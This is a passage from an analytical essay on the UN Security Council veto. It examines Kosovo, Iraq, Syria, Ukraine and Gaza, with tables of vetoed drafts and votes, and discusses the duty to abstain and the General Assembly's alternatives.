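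Four years after Kosovo, the United States, Britain and Spain did ask the Council for a resolution to clear the way for an invasion of Iraq. The Council had already voted unanimously in November 2002 to give Iraq a last chance to disarm. On 10 March 2003 President Jacques Chirac announced that France would vote against the new resolution. The sponsors withdrew their draft a week later, and the invasion began on 20 March. Britain argued that the Council's 1990 authorisation of force against Iraq had come back into effect. Chesterman (2025) recalls that President George W. Bush questioned whether the UN was still relevant.

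France's threat to veto the Iraq draft drew most of the blame for its failure, but may not have decided the outcome. Apart from the three sponsors, only Bulgaria had openly backed the draft, which left it five short of the nine votes it needed, so the Council might well have refused even if no member had a veto. No draft authorising war in Kosovo or Iraq reached a vote, so both refusals were at most pocket vetoes, in which the threat of a veto keeps a draft from being put to a vote.

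The two wars show that a veto restrains some states more than others. Russia or France could withhold the Council's approval, but neither could stop the American air force. Douglas Wilson, who worked at Britain's UN mission from 2009 to 2013, calls this "a feature, not a bug" in the Lieber Institute's *A UK Perspective on the Use of Force*, and writes that the Council cannot restrain permanent members that act outside it in their own interests as long as they are prepared to use their vetoes.

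When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, no permanent member protected it, and the Council authorised a coalition that drove it out. When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, the Council could not have condemned the invasion, because the United States could have vetoed the resolution. A strong permanent member can therefore act alone and also block any collective response. Weaker states, which are the most likely to need the Council's protection, cannot do either.

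The veto gave opponents of the Kosovo and Iraq wars very little influence over the decision to fight, but it gave them some influence over the settlement, because the intervening governments later wanted things that only the Council could give them. In June 1999 NATO governments needed the Council's agreement to put Kosovo under UN administration, and the resolution reaffirmed Yugoslavia's sovereignty over the province. Kosovo declared independence in 2008 but is still outside the UN, where Russia could veto its admission. In May 2003 the United States and Britain needed the Council to lift the sanctions on Iraq so that its oil could be sold normally.

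### The veto, nuclear weapons and peace among the great powers

Helal thinks people judge the Council by the wrong standard. He argues that its founders never meant it to protect every state from attack. At San Francisco, Bolivia proposed a list of events, such as an invasion, that would oblige the Council to intervene, and the great powers refused to accept any such duty. In his account, the Council is a concert, an arrangement through which the great powers manage their relations with one another. Its first purpose is to keep the peace among them, which it can do even when it fails to protect Kosovo or Iraq.

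The veto is meant, in part, to keep the great powers inside the organisation by assuring them that it cannot act against their vital interests. The League of Nations expelled the Soviet Union in 1939 for invading Finland, and Helal thinks Stalin insisted on a veto partly to prevent another expulsion. The events of 1950 offer some evidence that the veto has this effect. Stalin told Gottwald that he had sent his delegate back to the Council partly to stop the Americans from using its flag as cover, and he could hardly have hoped to do that without a veto.

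The veto also prevents a majority from ordering sanctions or approving force against any of the five permanent members, all of which now have nuclear weapons and could respond with them. If the Council voted for military action against Russia or the United States, it would be asking its members to risk their own destruction. If they declined, their refusal would show that states could ignore the Council's decisions.

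Wilson adds that the Council gives the great powers a permanent place to talk. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union never went to war and that no great powers have fought each other since Korea, though he grants that how much the Council contributed to this is open to question. Carla Monteleone, who studied the Council from 2010 to 2025, finds that it behaves more like a concert when confrontation is at its worst.

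Critics doubt that a veto keeps countries in an international organization. Each great power on the League of Nations Council had a veto, and Japan left even after using its own. A writer for E-International Relations overlooks this when asking whether Hitler or Mussolini would have found the League more attractive if those powers had held vetoes.

The larger objection is that nuclear deterrence explains the same peace. Governments with nuclear weapons avoid fighting each other because they fear the consequences, and they would presumably fear them under any voting rule. In *The basis of the veto power in the UN Security Council*, Pérez Gil (2026) firmly defends the veto and credits it and the Council with preventing catastrophic war for 81 years, but he also concedes that nuclear weapons prevent wars between great powers.

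The Korean War does not show whether the veto or nuclear weapons better explain the absence of war between permanent members. Communist China had neither in 1950. It tested its first bomb in 1964 and took over China's Security Council seat in 1971, so it has had both for as long as it has been a permanent member. Either explanation would predict its war with the United States in Korea and the absence of another since.

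In 1956 Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary. The Soviet Union vetoed a draft resolution in the Security Council, and the General Assembly then used Uniting for Peace to call on it to withdraw. The veto did not prevent collective condemnation, and the Assembly could also have recommended force. No government sent troops, because none wanted a war with a nuclear-armed Soviet Union over Hungary.

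This suggests that deterrence is the main reason the great powers have stayed at peace, and that the veto is a smaller safeguard. But the General Assembly can only recommend action, so the Hungarian case does not show what would happen if a Council majority could impose binding sanctions or a blockade on a nuclear power. Governments that would never choose a war with such a power might still end up in one while enforcing measures they had voted for, and the veto has kept the Council from running that risk.

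## Syria, 2011 to 2024: eighteen vetoed drafts during mass atrocities

A permanent member can use its veto to protect an ally as well as itself. Syria had no permanent seat, but Russia supported its president, Bashar al-Assad, when his security forces began shooting protesters in March 2011. The crackdown grew into a civil war that lasted until rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The UN human rights office estimates that the war killed more than 306,000 civilians in its first ten years.

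Russia vetoed eighteen draft resolutions on Syria between October 2011 and July 2023. China also vetoed ten of them and abstained on the other eight. Every draft received at least the nine votes it needed, so all eighteen would have passed if no member had a veto. The table groups them by purpose, with dates and votes from SCProcedure. An asterisk marks the drafts that China also vetoed.

| Purpose of the draft | Date of veto (yes–no–abstain) |
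|---|---|
| Condemn the government or back a peace plan | 4 Oct 2011* (9–2–4); 4 Feb 2012* (13–2–0) |
| Threaten or impose sanctions | 19 July 2012* (11–2–2); 28 Feb 2017* (9–3–3) |
| Refer Syria to the International Criminal Court | 22 May 2014* (13–2–0) |
| Stop the fighting in Aleppo or Idlib | 8 Oct 2016 (11–2–2); 5 Dec 2016* (11–3–1); 19 Sept 2019* (12–2–1) |
| Condemn or investigate chemical attacks | 12 Apr 2017 (10–2–3); 24 Oct 2017 (11–2–2); 16 Nov 2017 (11–2–2); 17 Nov 2017 (12–2–1); 10 Apr 2018 (12–2–1) |
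| Allow aid across the border | 20 Dec 2019* (13–2–0); 7 July 2020* (13–2–0); 10 July 2020* (13–2–0); 8 July 2022 (13–1–1); 11 July 2023 (13–1–1) |

### Condemnation, sanctions and the International Criminal Court

The earliest drafts made modest demands. In October 2011 European members wanted the Council to condemn "grave and systematic human rights violations" and demand that the Syrian government stop using force against civilians. They had removed sanctions from the text to avoid a veto, leaving only a statement that the Council would consider its options after 30 days. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution Condemning Syria's Crackdown* (2011) reports that Britain's ambassador put the number of dead at almost 3,000.

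In February 2012 Morocco proposed that the Council back the Arab League's peace plan for Syria. The draft contained no sanctions. Russia and China vetoed it, and the other thirteen members voted for it. Britain put the death toll at about 6,000 by then, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution on Syria* (2012).

By July 2012 the death toll was 17,000, and Western members proposed a draft threatening sanctions unless the government stopped using heavy weapons against towns within ten days. France's ambassador said the sponsors had known that Russia and China would veto it, but forced the vote because they would not be "accomplices to false diplomatic action" (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution on Syria That Would Have Threatened Sanctions*, 2012). The draft would also have renewed the mandate of the UN's unarmed observers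 in Syria. The next day the Council extended that mandate for a final 30 days, without the sanctions threat.

In May 2014 France proposed a draft resolution to refer Syria to the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for war crimes and crimes against humanity. Syria had not joined the Court, so without its government's consent only the Security Council could give the Court jurisdiction there. More than 160,000 people had died by then. The draft had 65 state sponsors.

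*The situation in the Middle East* (2014), the United Nations' record of the debate, contains a rare public admission of a pocket veto. A group of 58 states had been asking for a referral since January 2013. The American ambassador, Samantha Power, said nobody had put forward a draft in that time "because we were afraid that it would be vetoed".

China's delegate, Wang Min, called on all sides to respect human rights and humanitarian law but opposed the referral as harmful to peace talks (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2014). France answered that there was no peace process to harm. The sponsors had made their own exceptions. The Moscow Times' *Russia, China Veto UN Bid to Refer Syria to International Court* (2014) reports that the United States backed the draft only after securing protection for Israel over the Golan Heights, the Syrian territory that Israel occupies. Argentina voted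 for the draft but declined to sponsor it because it thought the terms of the referral undermined the Court's founding treaty.

Russia began fighting in the war in September 2015. In October 2016, while Russian and Syrian aircraft were bombing rebel-held eastern Aleppo, France and Spain proposed halting all military flights over the city. Russia vetoed the draft. Its ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, protested that nobody had ever asked a permanent member to vote for a resolution on its own conduct without its prior consent, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Two Draft Resolutions on Syria*. He was wrong, since the Soviet Union had vetoed a draft on its intervention in Hungary in 1956 and the United States had vetoed one on Panama in 1989. Russia and China later vetoed calls for a truce in Aleppo that December and in Idlib in September 2019, the last veto listed in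 Daily Sabah's *Russia's 13 UN Security Council vetoes on Syria* (2019).

### Libya and regime change

Russia defended its first veto mainly by pointing to Libya. In March 2011 the Council had authorised "all necessary measures" to protect Libyan civilians, with Russia, China and three other members abstaining. NATO's air campaign then helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, complained in October that an arms embargo had become a naval blockade and that a demand for a ceasefire had led to a civil war. He said Russia was not an advocate of Assad's regime but feared that its collapse would destabilise the region. China's ambassador, Li Baodong, emphasised sovereignty and non-interference.

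Other governments shared the complaint about Libya. South Africa had voted for the Libyan resolution, but in October 2011 it abstained on the Syrian draft. Its ambassador said that states had gone far beyond the Council's mandates and that the draft's sponsors had refused to add language opposing military intervention. Brazil, India and Lebanon also abstained. A committee of British MPs concluded in 2016 that the Libyan operation had drifted from protecting civilians into regime change.

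Libya is a weaker explanation for the later vetoes. By February 2012 the sponsors had reassured India and South Africa enough that both voted for the Arab League plan. India's ambassador pointed out that the text did not call for a military option. Russia's remaining objection was that influential governments were working for a change of regime. This had some basis, because the Arab League wanted Assad to hand power to his deputy and Western leaders had been calling on him to go since the previous August. But a veto on those grounds protects a ruler from political pressure rather than preventing foreign military intervention.

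Libya is an even weaker explanation for Russia's vetoes of aid convoys and of the renewal of an investigation it had voted to create. Dmitry Polyanskiy, Russia's deputy ambassador, gave a simpler explanation when he said Russia would never hesitate to use the veto to protect "our interests and those of our allies", as well as those of its partners at the UN (quoted in Security Council Report, 2023). China's record fits its stated principle somewhat better. It vetoed both drafts that threatened or imposed sanctions on Syria, including the one over chemical weapons, but abstained on the five that would have condemned or investigated chemical attacks.

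### The chemical-weapons agreement of 2013

The Council did reach one major agreement during the war's early years. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in suburbs of Damascus. The United States prepared to bomb Syria without asking the Council. British MPs voted against joining in, and President Barack Obama sought approval from Congress, which was reluctant to give it. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. American and Russian negotiators agreed on terms in Geneva on 14 September, and on 27 September the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2118, which required Syria to admit inspectors and destroy its stockpile by mid-2014.

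Resolution 2118 passed because Russia, for once, disliked what would happen if the Council failed to agree. When the Council failed to condemn Assad or refer him to a court, he carried on as before, but without an agreement in September 2013, American aircraft might have attacked him. The agreement required him to give up his chemical weapons but left him in power, and the governments that wanted him gone now needed his cooperation. It also suited the United States, because air strikes could not have destroyed the whole stockpile and Obama might have lost the vote in Congress to authorize them.

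The wording also helped. The Council condemned the attack without saying who had carried it out. It said it would impose measures under Chapter VII of the Charter, which covers sanctions and force, if Syria broke the terms. But any such measures would need another resolution, which Russia could veto.

Syria shipped out the last of some 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals in June 2014. The Council decision behind this removed more military capability than any other it made during the war, but it did not remove everything, and chemical attacks continued. In August 2015 the Council unanimously created an investigative team to establish who was responsible, run jointly by the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The team blamed the government for several attacks and the Islamic State group for others.

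Western members then asked for the sanctions that Resolution 2118 had provided for, and in February 2017 Russia and China vetoed them. That April a sarin attack on the town of Khan Sheikhoun killed more than 80 people, and Russia vetoed a draft condemning it. In less than a month that October and November, Russia vetoed three attempts to renew the investigators' mandate, according to Arab News' *Russia's 12 UN vetoes on Syria* (2018). The last would have extended it by only 30 days. The team closed, and in April 2018 Russia vetoed an American proposal to replace it.

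Two months later the OPCW's member states, none of which has a veto there, voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation name those responsible itself. A new OPCW team later blamed the Syrian air force for a chlorine attack on the town of Douma in April 2018.

### Aid across the border

UN agencies normally work in a country with its government's consent, and Assad's government would not let enough aid through to areas it did not control. In July 2014 the Council unanimously allowed the agencies to enter at four border crossings by notifying Damascus, without its consent. Bab al-Salam and Bab al-Hawa led from Turkey, Al Yarubiyah from Iraq and Al-Ramtha from Jordan. Some international lawyers argued that the UN could use these routes without the Council's permission because Syria was withholding consent arbitrarily, but the UN's own lawyers would not rely on that view.

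The permission had an end date, so the Council had to vote on it repeatedly. The Council renewed it unanimously in 2014, 2015 and 2016. Russia and China abstained in 2017 and 2018, arguing that the arrangement was an emergency measure and that aid should go through government territory instead. From 2019 Russia used its veto to bargain over each renewal. Without an agreement the crossings would close, which Russia minded much less than most other members did.

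| Round | Drafts Russia vetoed | Russia's own drafts | What the Council adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2019 to Jan 2020 | Three crossings for 12 months | Two crossings for six months | Two crossings for six months |
| July 2020 | Two crossings for 12 months, then for six | One crossing for six months, then for 12 | One crossing for 12 months |
| July 2022 | One crossing for up to 12 months | One crossing for six months | One crossing for six months |
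| July 2023 | One crossing for nine months | One crossing for six months | Nothing |

In each of the first three rounds, the Council voted down Russia's draft and then adopted a resolution with the same number of crossings for the same period. In January 2020 the sponsors, Belgium and Germany, gave up the Al Yarubiyah crossing on the day of the vote to secure adoption. Britain and the United States abstained because they thought the resolution conceded too much. The crossing had brought medicine and other aid to about 1.3 million people in north-eastern Syria, according to Security Council Report's *Syria* (2020). Within weeks, hundreds of thousands of medical items were stuck on trucks in Iraq, a UN official told the Council (United Nations, 2020).

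The next round took five votes in less than a week, according to Security Council Report's *August 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020). Russia and China vetoed a draft that kept both Turkish crossings open for 12 months. The Council then rejected a Russian draft that kept only Bab al-Hawa open, for six months. Russia and China vetoed a second draft for both crossings, this time for six months. On the evening of Friday 10 July, the Council rejected a draft that kept only Bab al-Hawa open for 12 months, and the old mandate expired at midnight. On Saturday the Council adopted a resolution that kept only Bab al-Hawa open for 12 months.

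The majority got a 12-month renewal, although Russia had first proposed six months, and the adopted text left out the report Russia wanted on the harm done by Western sanctions. But no later renewal restored a lost crossing, so the majority began each negotiation with less to defend. The Dominican Republic, which supported the aid, abstained in protest at the loss of Bab al-Salam.

Renewals in July 2021 and January 2023 passed without a veto, and diplomats expected another late compromise in July 2023. Brazil and Switzerland proposed 12 months and Russia proposed six. On the last day the elected members settled on nine. The United Arab Emirates relayed an offer from Russia and Syria of six months, with three more if Damascus agreed in writing, but the sponsors thought most members would reject it. On 11 July Russia vetoed the nine-month draft. Its own six-month draft got two votes in favour,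 and Britain, France and the United States voted against it. France objected that a six-month term would end in the middle of winter, although all three countries had accepted such a term in July 2022.

Russia had previously used its veto as a bargaining step and then resumed negotiations, but this time it did not resume them. According to Security Council Report's *August 2023 Monthly Forecast* (2023), circumstances had changed. Syria had consented to opening two other crossings after an earthquake in February, which gave Russia an alternative to cite, and more governments were restoring relations with Assad. Two days after the veto, Syria gave the UN permission to use Bab al-Hawa for six months "in full cooperation and coordination" with the government.

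Syria attached conditions, including that the Red Cross and the Syrian Arab Red Crescent supervise aid distribution in the north-west. The UN's humanitarian office replied that neither organisation was present there. After further talks, UN convoys began using Bab al-Hawa again in September. The American ambassador had said the mechanism was helping 2.7 million people a month, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Two Draft Resolutions Aimed at Renewing Cross-Border Humanitarian Operations*. Most of the aid could now resume, but Assad had gained the power to stop it.

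### What the blocked drafts would have changed

Eleven of the eighteen drafts would have had some practical or legal effect of their own. Five of these were about aid, four about the chemical-weapons investigators, one about the International Criminal Court and one about sanctions. The other seven contained demands or threats that the Council had no agreed means of enforcing.

The aftermath of General Assembly resolutions suggests that those seven would have achieved little. Less than two weeks after the veto of February 2012, the Assembly endorsed the Arab League plan by 137 votes to 12, but the government kept shelling Homs. In December 2016, four days after Russia and China vetoed a truce in Aleppo, the Assembly demanded an end to the fighting by 122 votes to 13. Assad's forces took the rest of the city within two weeks. The comparison is imperfect because Assembly resolutions are not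 binding. But Assad also ignored demands in binding resolutions that Russia had supported, and in 2016 Russia could have stopped its own bombing without any resolution.

Of the eleven, the aid drafts would have made the most immediate difference, above all by keeping the Al Yarubiyah crossing open. Losing the investigators meant that for about seven months no international body had the job of naming those behind chemical attacks. A referral to the Court would probably have produced arrest warrants but few early arrests. The Council referred Darfur to the Court in 2005, and Sudan's president stayed in office for a decade after the first warrant against him. UN sanctions would have bound every state, but Russia, Syria's main arms supplier, might not have enforced them.

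The veto had more effect than these drafts show, because their sponsors wrote them with the veto in mind. Britain and Germany wanted sanctions in 2011, and the United States wanted an arms embargo. A Council without a veto might have adopted both while the death toll was still in the thousands. It is much less likely to have sent troops or aircraft, given how reluctant Western governments were to act in 2013.

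Russia's air force contributed more to Assad's survival than its veto did. It intervened in September 2015 at Assad's invitation, so Russia did not need a Security Council vote. When rebels advanced on Damascus in late 2024, Russia did not mount a comparable rescue, and its veto did not help him.

### The General Assembly's evidence body

On 21 December 2016, as the last rebels were leaving eastern Aleppo, the General Assembly created the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism for Syria by 105 votes to 15, with 52 abstentions. It was a partial substitute for the referral that Russia and China had vetoed in 2014. The Mechanism collects and preserves evidence of the most serious crimes committed in Syria since March 2011 and prepares files for prosecutors. It cannot charge or try anyone or compel a government to cooperate.

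Russia objected that the Assembly had exceeded its powers under the Charter, but it had no veto there. Liechtenstein, which led the effort, had avoided the need for a binding Council decision by proposing a body that would give its evidence to courts with their own jurisdiction. Several European countries allow their courts to try crimes against humanity committed abroad. In January 2022 a German court in Koblenz sentenced Anwar Raslan, a former Syrian intelligence colonel, to life in prison for such crimes.

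Assad's government never let the Mechanism's staff into Syria. The Mechanism's head, Robert Petit, first visited Damascus in December 2024, two weeks after Assad fled to Moscow, and found that the security services had left behind huge numbers of documents.

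## Ukraine and Gaza: vetoes by a warring state and by an ally

Russia used its veto to protect an allied government in Syria, but over Ukraine it has used the veto to protect itself, first when it seized Crimea in 2014 and again after it invaded the rest of the country in February 2022. The United States has used its veto to protect Israel during the war in Gaza. That war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas and other Palestinian armed groups killed roughly 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages. By September 2025 it had killed more than 65,000 Palestinians, according to figures from Gaza's health authorities in UN News' *Security Council*.

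### Russia's vetoes on Ukraine

Russia has vetoed four draft resolutions on Ukraine and two amendments. China abstained on all four drafts.

| Date | What the text would have done | Yes–no–abstain |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2014 | Declare the coming referendum in Crimea invalid | 13–1–1 |
| 29 July 2015 | Create a tribunal for the shooting-down of Flight MH17 | 11–1–3 |
| 25 February 2022 | Deplore the invasion and require Russia to withdraw | 11–1–3 |
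| 30 September 2022 | Condemn referendums in four occupied regions | 10–1–4 |
| 24 February 2025 | Add Ukraine's sovereignty and territorial integrity to an American text | At least 9 in favour |
| 24 February 2025 | Add a call for a just and lasting peace to the same text | At least 9 in favour |

Russia cast the first of these vetoes the day before the referendum in Crimea, which its troops already controlled, and annexed the peninsula three days after the veto. Its ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, argued that an unconstitutional coup had removed Ukraine's president and that Crimeans had a right to decide their own future. Russian officials also cited Kosovo's independence as a precedent. In September 2022, Russia cast its veto on the same day that President Vladimir Putin signed treaties annexing four more regions.

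In the 2015 draft, Malaysia proposed an international tribunal for the missile strike that brought down a Malaysian airliner over eastern Ukraine and killed 298 people. Churkin called this premature because the criminal investigation was unfinished and had excluded Russia. The Netherlands, which had lost more citizens than any other country, tried suspects in its own courts instead. In November 2022 Dutch judges convicted two Russians and a Ukrainian in their absence and sentenced them to life in prison, but none of them has served any of that sentence.

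The United States and Albania softened their draft of February 2022 before the vote, changing "condemns" to "deplores" and removing a reference to Chapter VII. They hoped that China would abstain rather than join Russia's veto, and China did abstain. Russia maintained that it was defending the people of the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, after eight years of attacks by Kyiv, and it invoked the Charter's right of self-defence. In March 2022 the International Court of Justice noted that it had seen no evidence for Russia's allegation of genocide in the Donbas and ordered Russia, by 13 votes to 2, to suspend its operations, but Russia ignored the order.

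That September Russia's next ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, asked whether the draft resolution's sponsors seriously expected his country to vote to condemn itself. He accused them of provoking a veto so that they could complain about it. He was partly right, since the sponsors knew the draft would fail and wanted the vote on record.

By February 2025 the United States, under President Donald Trump, was trying to mediate and no longer wanted to blame Russia. On the third anniversary of the invasion, it put the same short text to the General Assembly and the Security Council. The text called for a swift end to the conflict without saying who had started it. In the Assembly, European governments amended it to describe a full-scale invasion by Russia and support Ukraine's territorial integrity. The amended version passed by 93 votes to 8, with 73 abstentions, and the United States abstained on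 its own resolution.

In the Council, Russia vetoed the two European amendments in the table. The American text then passed unamended as Resolution 2774, by ten votes to none, with the five European members abstaining. Britain and France could have vetoed it but chose not to. The veto explains much of the difference between the two results, because both amendments had enough support to pass.

The vetoes probably did little to prolong the fighting, since no Council majority was going to send troops against a nuclear-armed Russia. They may have mattered more for sanctions. UN sanctions would have bound every UN member state, whereas those imposed by the EU, the United States and their partners left China and India free to keep buying Russian oil. But a sanctions resolution might have failed even without a veto. In February 2022, eleven Council members voted for a draft that contained no sanctions.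 A resolution needs nine votes, so a tougher draft would have failed if three of those eleven had withheld their support.

### The duty to abstain

Many governments think Russia should not have voted on most of these texts. Under Article 27(3) of the Charter, "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting" on decisions under Chapter VI, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes, and when the Council encourages states to settle a local dispute through a regional body. The duty does not apply to decisions on sanctions and force under Chapter VII. The great powers had insisted at Yalta on keeping their vetoes over those decisions, even in their own disputes.

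Council members observed the rule at first. Security Council Report cites eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951, four by India, three by Britain and one by Egypt. The legal scholar Enrico Milano counted 16 breaches between 1952 and 1990. Argentina cited the rule in June 1960, when it took no part in a vote on Israel's removal of the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from Argentine territory. Britain took no part in a 1980 vote on Southern Rhodesia, which it was administering, but did not give the rule as its reason.

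The duty is easy to avoid. A member can argue that the matter is a "situation" rather than a "dispute", that it is not itself a party, or that the draft falls under Chapter VII. Britain made the last argument in 1982, when Panama objected to its voting on a resolution requiring Argentina to leave the Falkland Islands. Members usually identify Chapter VII drafts as such, but they have no such custom for Chapter VI, and they sometimes leave the point vague because that helps them agree. The Charter also doesn't specify who decides whether a member is a party. If the Council had to settle that by a substantive vote, the member concerned could veto the decision.

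No Council member mentioned the duty to abstain when Russia vetoed the Crimean draft in 2014. Security Council Report suggests that the other permanent members may have been wary of a rule that others could later use against them. Liechtenstein raised the duty in the General Assembly twelve days later, and since 2022 countries have raised it often. After the veto of February 2022, Norway told the Council that "in the spirit of the Charter" Russia should have abstained, wording that avoided claiming that the Charter's text required it. In September 2024 world leaders called for full adherence to the article containing the duty in the Pact for the Future, a UN statement on international cooperation. Nine countries, some speaking for larger groups, repeated the call at a Council debate in November 2025, but none was a Council member.

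Akira Kato, who has written on the rule's revival, finds no tacit agreement to end the duty to abstain and concludes that it still binds Council members, despite decades of disregard. One could argue that this disregard has abolished the duty, just as practice has already changed how members read the article's "concurring votes". But many governments now demand compliance. This supports Kato's view, because a practice that many states object to is weak evidence of a general agreement.

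Reviving the rule would be harder than showing that it survives. Milano proposes that the Council adopt a resolution or statement resuming the practice, but the permanent members have little reason to help. The General Assembly could define a "dispute" and a "party" in a non-binding resolution. It could also ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion, but governments could not control the wording. Larry Johnson, who writes on UN law, makes the simplest proposal. He suggests that sponsors write "Chapter VI" into their drafts so that a party to the dispute can't claim that another chapter applies.

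Even strict compliance with the duty to abstain would have changed only some of the results. Russia could still have vetoed the MH17 tribunal, because that draft cited Chapter VII. The Crimean draft and the two amendments look like Chapter VI matters, and lawyers could argue either way about the two drafts of 2022. A sponsor relying on the duty would also have to give up most binding measures, since the Council mainly makes recommendations under Chapter VI. The duty also applies only to parties to a dispute. The United States armed Israel, but on the usual reading that did not make it a party to Israel's dispute with the Palestinians, so the rule would not have prevented any of its Gaza vetoes.

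### The American vetoes on Gaza

The United States cast eight vetoes between October 2023 and September 2025, seven on the war in Gaza and one on Palestine's application to join the UN.

| Date | What the text called for | Yes–no–abstain | Main American objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2023 | Humanitarian pauses | 12–1–2 | It did not mention Israel's right to defend itself |
| 8 December 2023 | Immediate humanitarian ceasefire | 13–1–1 | Hamas would stay in power and attack again |
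| 22 December 2023 | Urgent suspension of hostilities (Russian amendment) | 10–1–4 | It restored wording that Washington had negotiated out |
| 20 February 2024 | Immediate humanitarian ceasefire | 13–1–1 | It would endanger talks on a truce and the hostages |
| 18 April 2024 | UN membership for Palestine | 12–1–2 | Statehood should come through talks with Israel |
| 20 November 2024 | Unconditional ceasefire | 14–1–0 | It did not make the ceasefire depend on freeing the hostages |
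| 4 June 2025 | Permanent, unconditional ceasefire | 14–1–0 | It did not condemn Hamas or tell it to disarm |
| 18 September 2025 | Permanent, unconditional ceasefire and unrestricted aid | 14–1–0 | Hamas would stay in power and regroup |

In the early months, American diplomats mostly asked for time. President Joe Biden was visiting Israel on the day of the first veto, and his ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, said the Council should let that diplomacy play out. Later, their arguments were mainly about the hostages and the future of Hamas.

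The November 2024 draft demanded a ceasefire and the release of the hostages by Hamas, but neither demand depended on the other. The American delegate, Robert Wood, said his government could not support a ceasefire unless it was tied to the hostages' release, according to UN Geneva's *United States vetoes Gaza ceasefire resolution at Security Council*. If Israel had to stop fighting regardless of what Hamas did, Hamas could keep the hostages to bargain with.

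In June 2025 Dorothy Shea, the acting US ambassador, said the United States would not support any text unless it condemned Hamas and called on it to disarm and leave Gaza. She also blamed Hamas for rejecting several ceasefire offers, including one the previous weekend, according to UN Geneva's *US vetoes Security Council resolution demanding permanent ceasefire in Gaza*.

By September 2025 experts had confirmed famine in Gaza. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution on Gaza Ceasefire* (2025) records the debate. Denmark, introducing the draft for all ten elected members, said its only purpose was to ease suffering and help end the war. The American delegate, Morgan Ortagus, blamed Hamas for the suffering and accused the sponsors of falsely equating Hamas's terrorism with Israel's self-defence. Israel's delegate denied any policy of starvation and said that 226 aid trucks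 had entered the previous day. France agreed that Hamas must disarm and have no part in governing Gaza, but still voted for the draft. Britain also voted for it, arguing that Israel's expanding offensive was making a hostage deal less likely.

Events partly support the American position on the hostages. Most of those who came home alive did so under negotiated truces, in exchange for Palestinian prisoners, which suggests that a release had to be part of a bargain. But Israeli forces rescued only eight alive in two years of war, so it is hard to show that continued fighting was the way to free the rest. The American argument also did not justify Israel's restrictions on food, which the September draft would have required it to lift.

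### Waiting for the right text

The United States let three resolutions on Gaza through by abstaining. The first, in November 2023, called for humanitarian pauses. The second, that December, was about aid. Before the vote, American negotiators weakened it from a call for an "urgent suspension of hostilities" to a call only for steps to create the conditions for a halt. Russia's amendment of 22 December would have restored the stronger wording.

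The third resolution followed a failed American draft. On 22 March 2024 the United States proposed a text that called an immediate and sustained ceasefire "imperative" and linked it to the hostage talks. Eleven members voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed it, as they had vetoed an American draft the previous October. Algeria also voted against. Critics objected that the text called a ceasefire desirable without demanding one. Russia added that it would leave Israel free to attack Rafah, the southern city where more than a million people had taken refuge.

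Three days later the elected members proposed a resolution that plainly demanded a ceasefire for the remaining two weeks of Ramadan and the release of all hostages. It passed by 14 votes to none, with the United States abstaining. The text lacked the condemnation of Hamas that Washington had asked for, so Washington did not always treat that omission as grounds for a veto. American officials then called the resolution non-binding, which other members disputed, and Israel fought on through Ramadan.

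After that, the Council adopted only US-drafted texts on ending the war. In June 2024 it voted 14 to none, with Russia abstaining, to endorse a three-stage ceasefire plan that Biden had announced. Israel and Hamas accepted a ceasefire on similar lines in January 2025, but Israel resumed its offensive two months later. The vetoes of June and September 2025 followed.

On 17 November 2025 the Council adopted another American text, Resolution 2803, by 13 votes to none, with Russia and China abstaining. The United States had already brokered a ceasefire that took effect in October. The resolution endorsed Trump's plan for Gaza and welcomed a Board of Peace, chaired by Trump, to oversee its government and reconstruction. It also authorised an international stabilisation force until the end of 2027. Russia had circulated a rival draft but did not put it to a vote. Russia and China objected that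 the resolution gave the Council little control over the new bodies and said too little about a Palestinian state. They let it pass partly because it had the support of the Palestinian Authority and several Arab governments, which had secured wording on a possible path to statehood that was missing from early American drafts.

This vote came twenty-five months after the first American veto, during which the reported death toll in Gaza rose from about 3,500 to more than 69,000. The United States could wait because the default outcome, a continuing war, was much worse for the governments that wanted a ceasefire than for Washington.

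A veto lets a state block everyone else's proposals for as long as it likes, but to pass its own it also needs something the others want. In March 2024 the American text on Gaza failed because Russia and China had vetoes too, and the elected members had their own text ready. By November 2025 there was no serious alternative to an American text, because the ceasefire depended on American pressure on Israel, which the Arab governments did not want to lose. Russia did not have to write the text it got on Ukraine in February 2025. It had refused every draft that blamed it until an American government proposed one that did not.

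It is much less clear that the ceasefire drafts would have ended the fighting sooner. None of them threatened sanctions, and Israel disregarded the Ramadan resolution, which did pass. An American vote in favour might have mattered more than the text, because it would have shown Israel that its main arms supplier wanted the war to stop. The United States withheld that signal by vetoing, though an American president could also have sent it without the Council.

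### What the General Assembly did instead

Two days after Russia's veto of February 2022, the Council referred Ukraine to the Assembly under the Uniting for Peace procedure. Russia voted against the referral but could not veto it because the question was procedural. The referral opened the Assembly's eleventh emergency special session. On 2 March the Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to deplore the invasion and demand that Russia withdraw. In October it voted 143 to 5 to reject Russia's new annexations.

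On Gaza, the General Assembly could use its tenth emergency session, which was still open. Members had convened it in 1997 over Israeli actions in occupied East Jerusalem and the other Palestinian territories. The Assembly called for a truce in October 2023 by 121 votes to 14. It demanded a ceasefire that December by 153 votes to 10, and again in December 2024 by 158 to 9.

Neither Russia nor Israel stopped fighting in response to General Assembly resolutions. Assembly majorities can also shrink. In February 2025, a Ukrainian and European resolution calling on Russia to withdraw got 93 votes, down from 141 three years earlier, and the United States voted against it.

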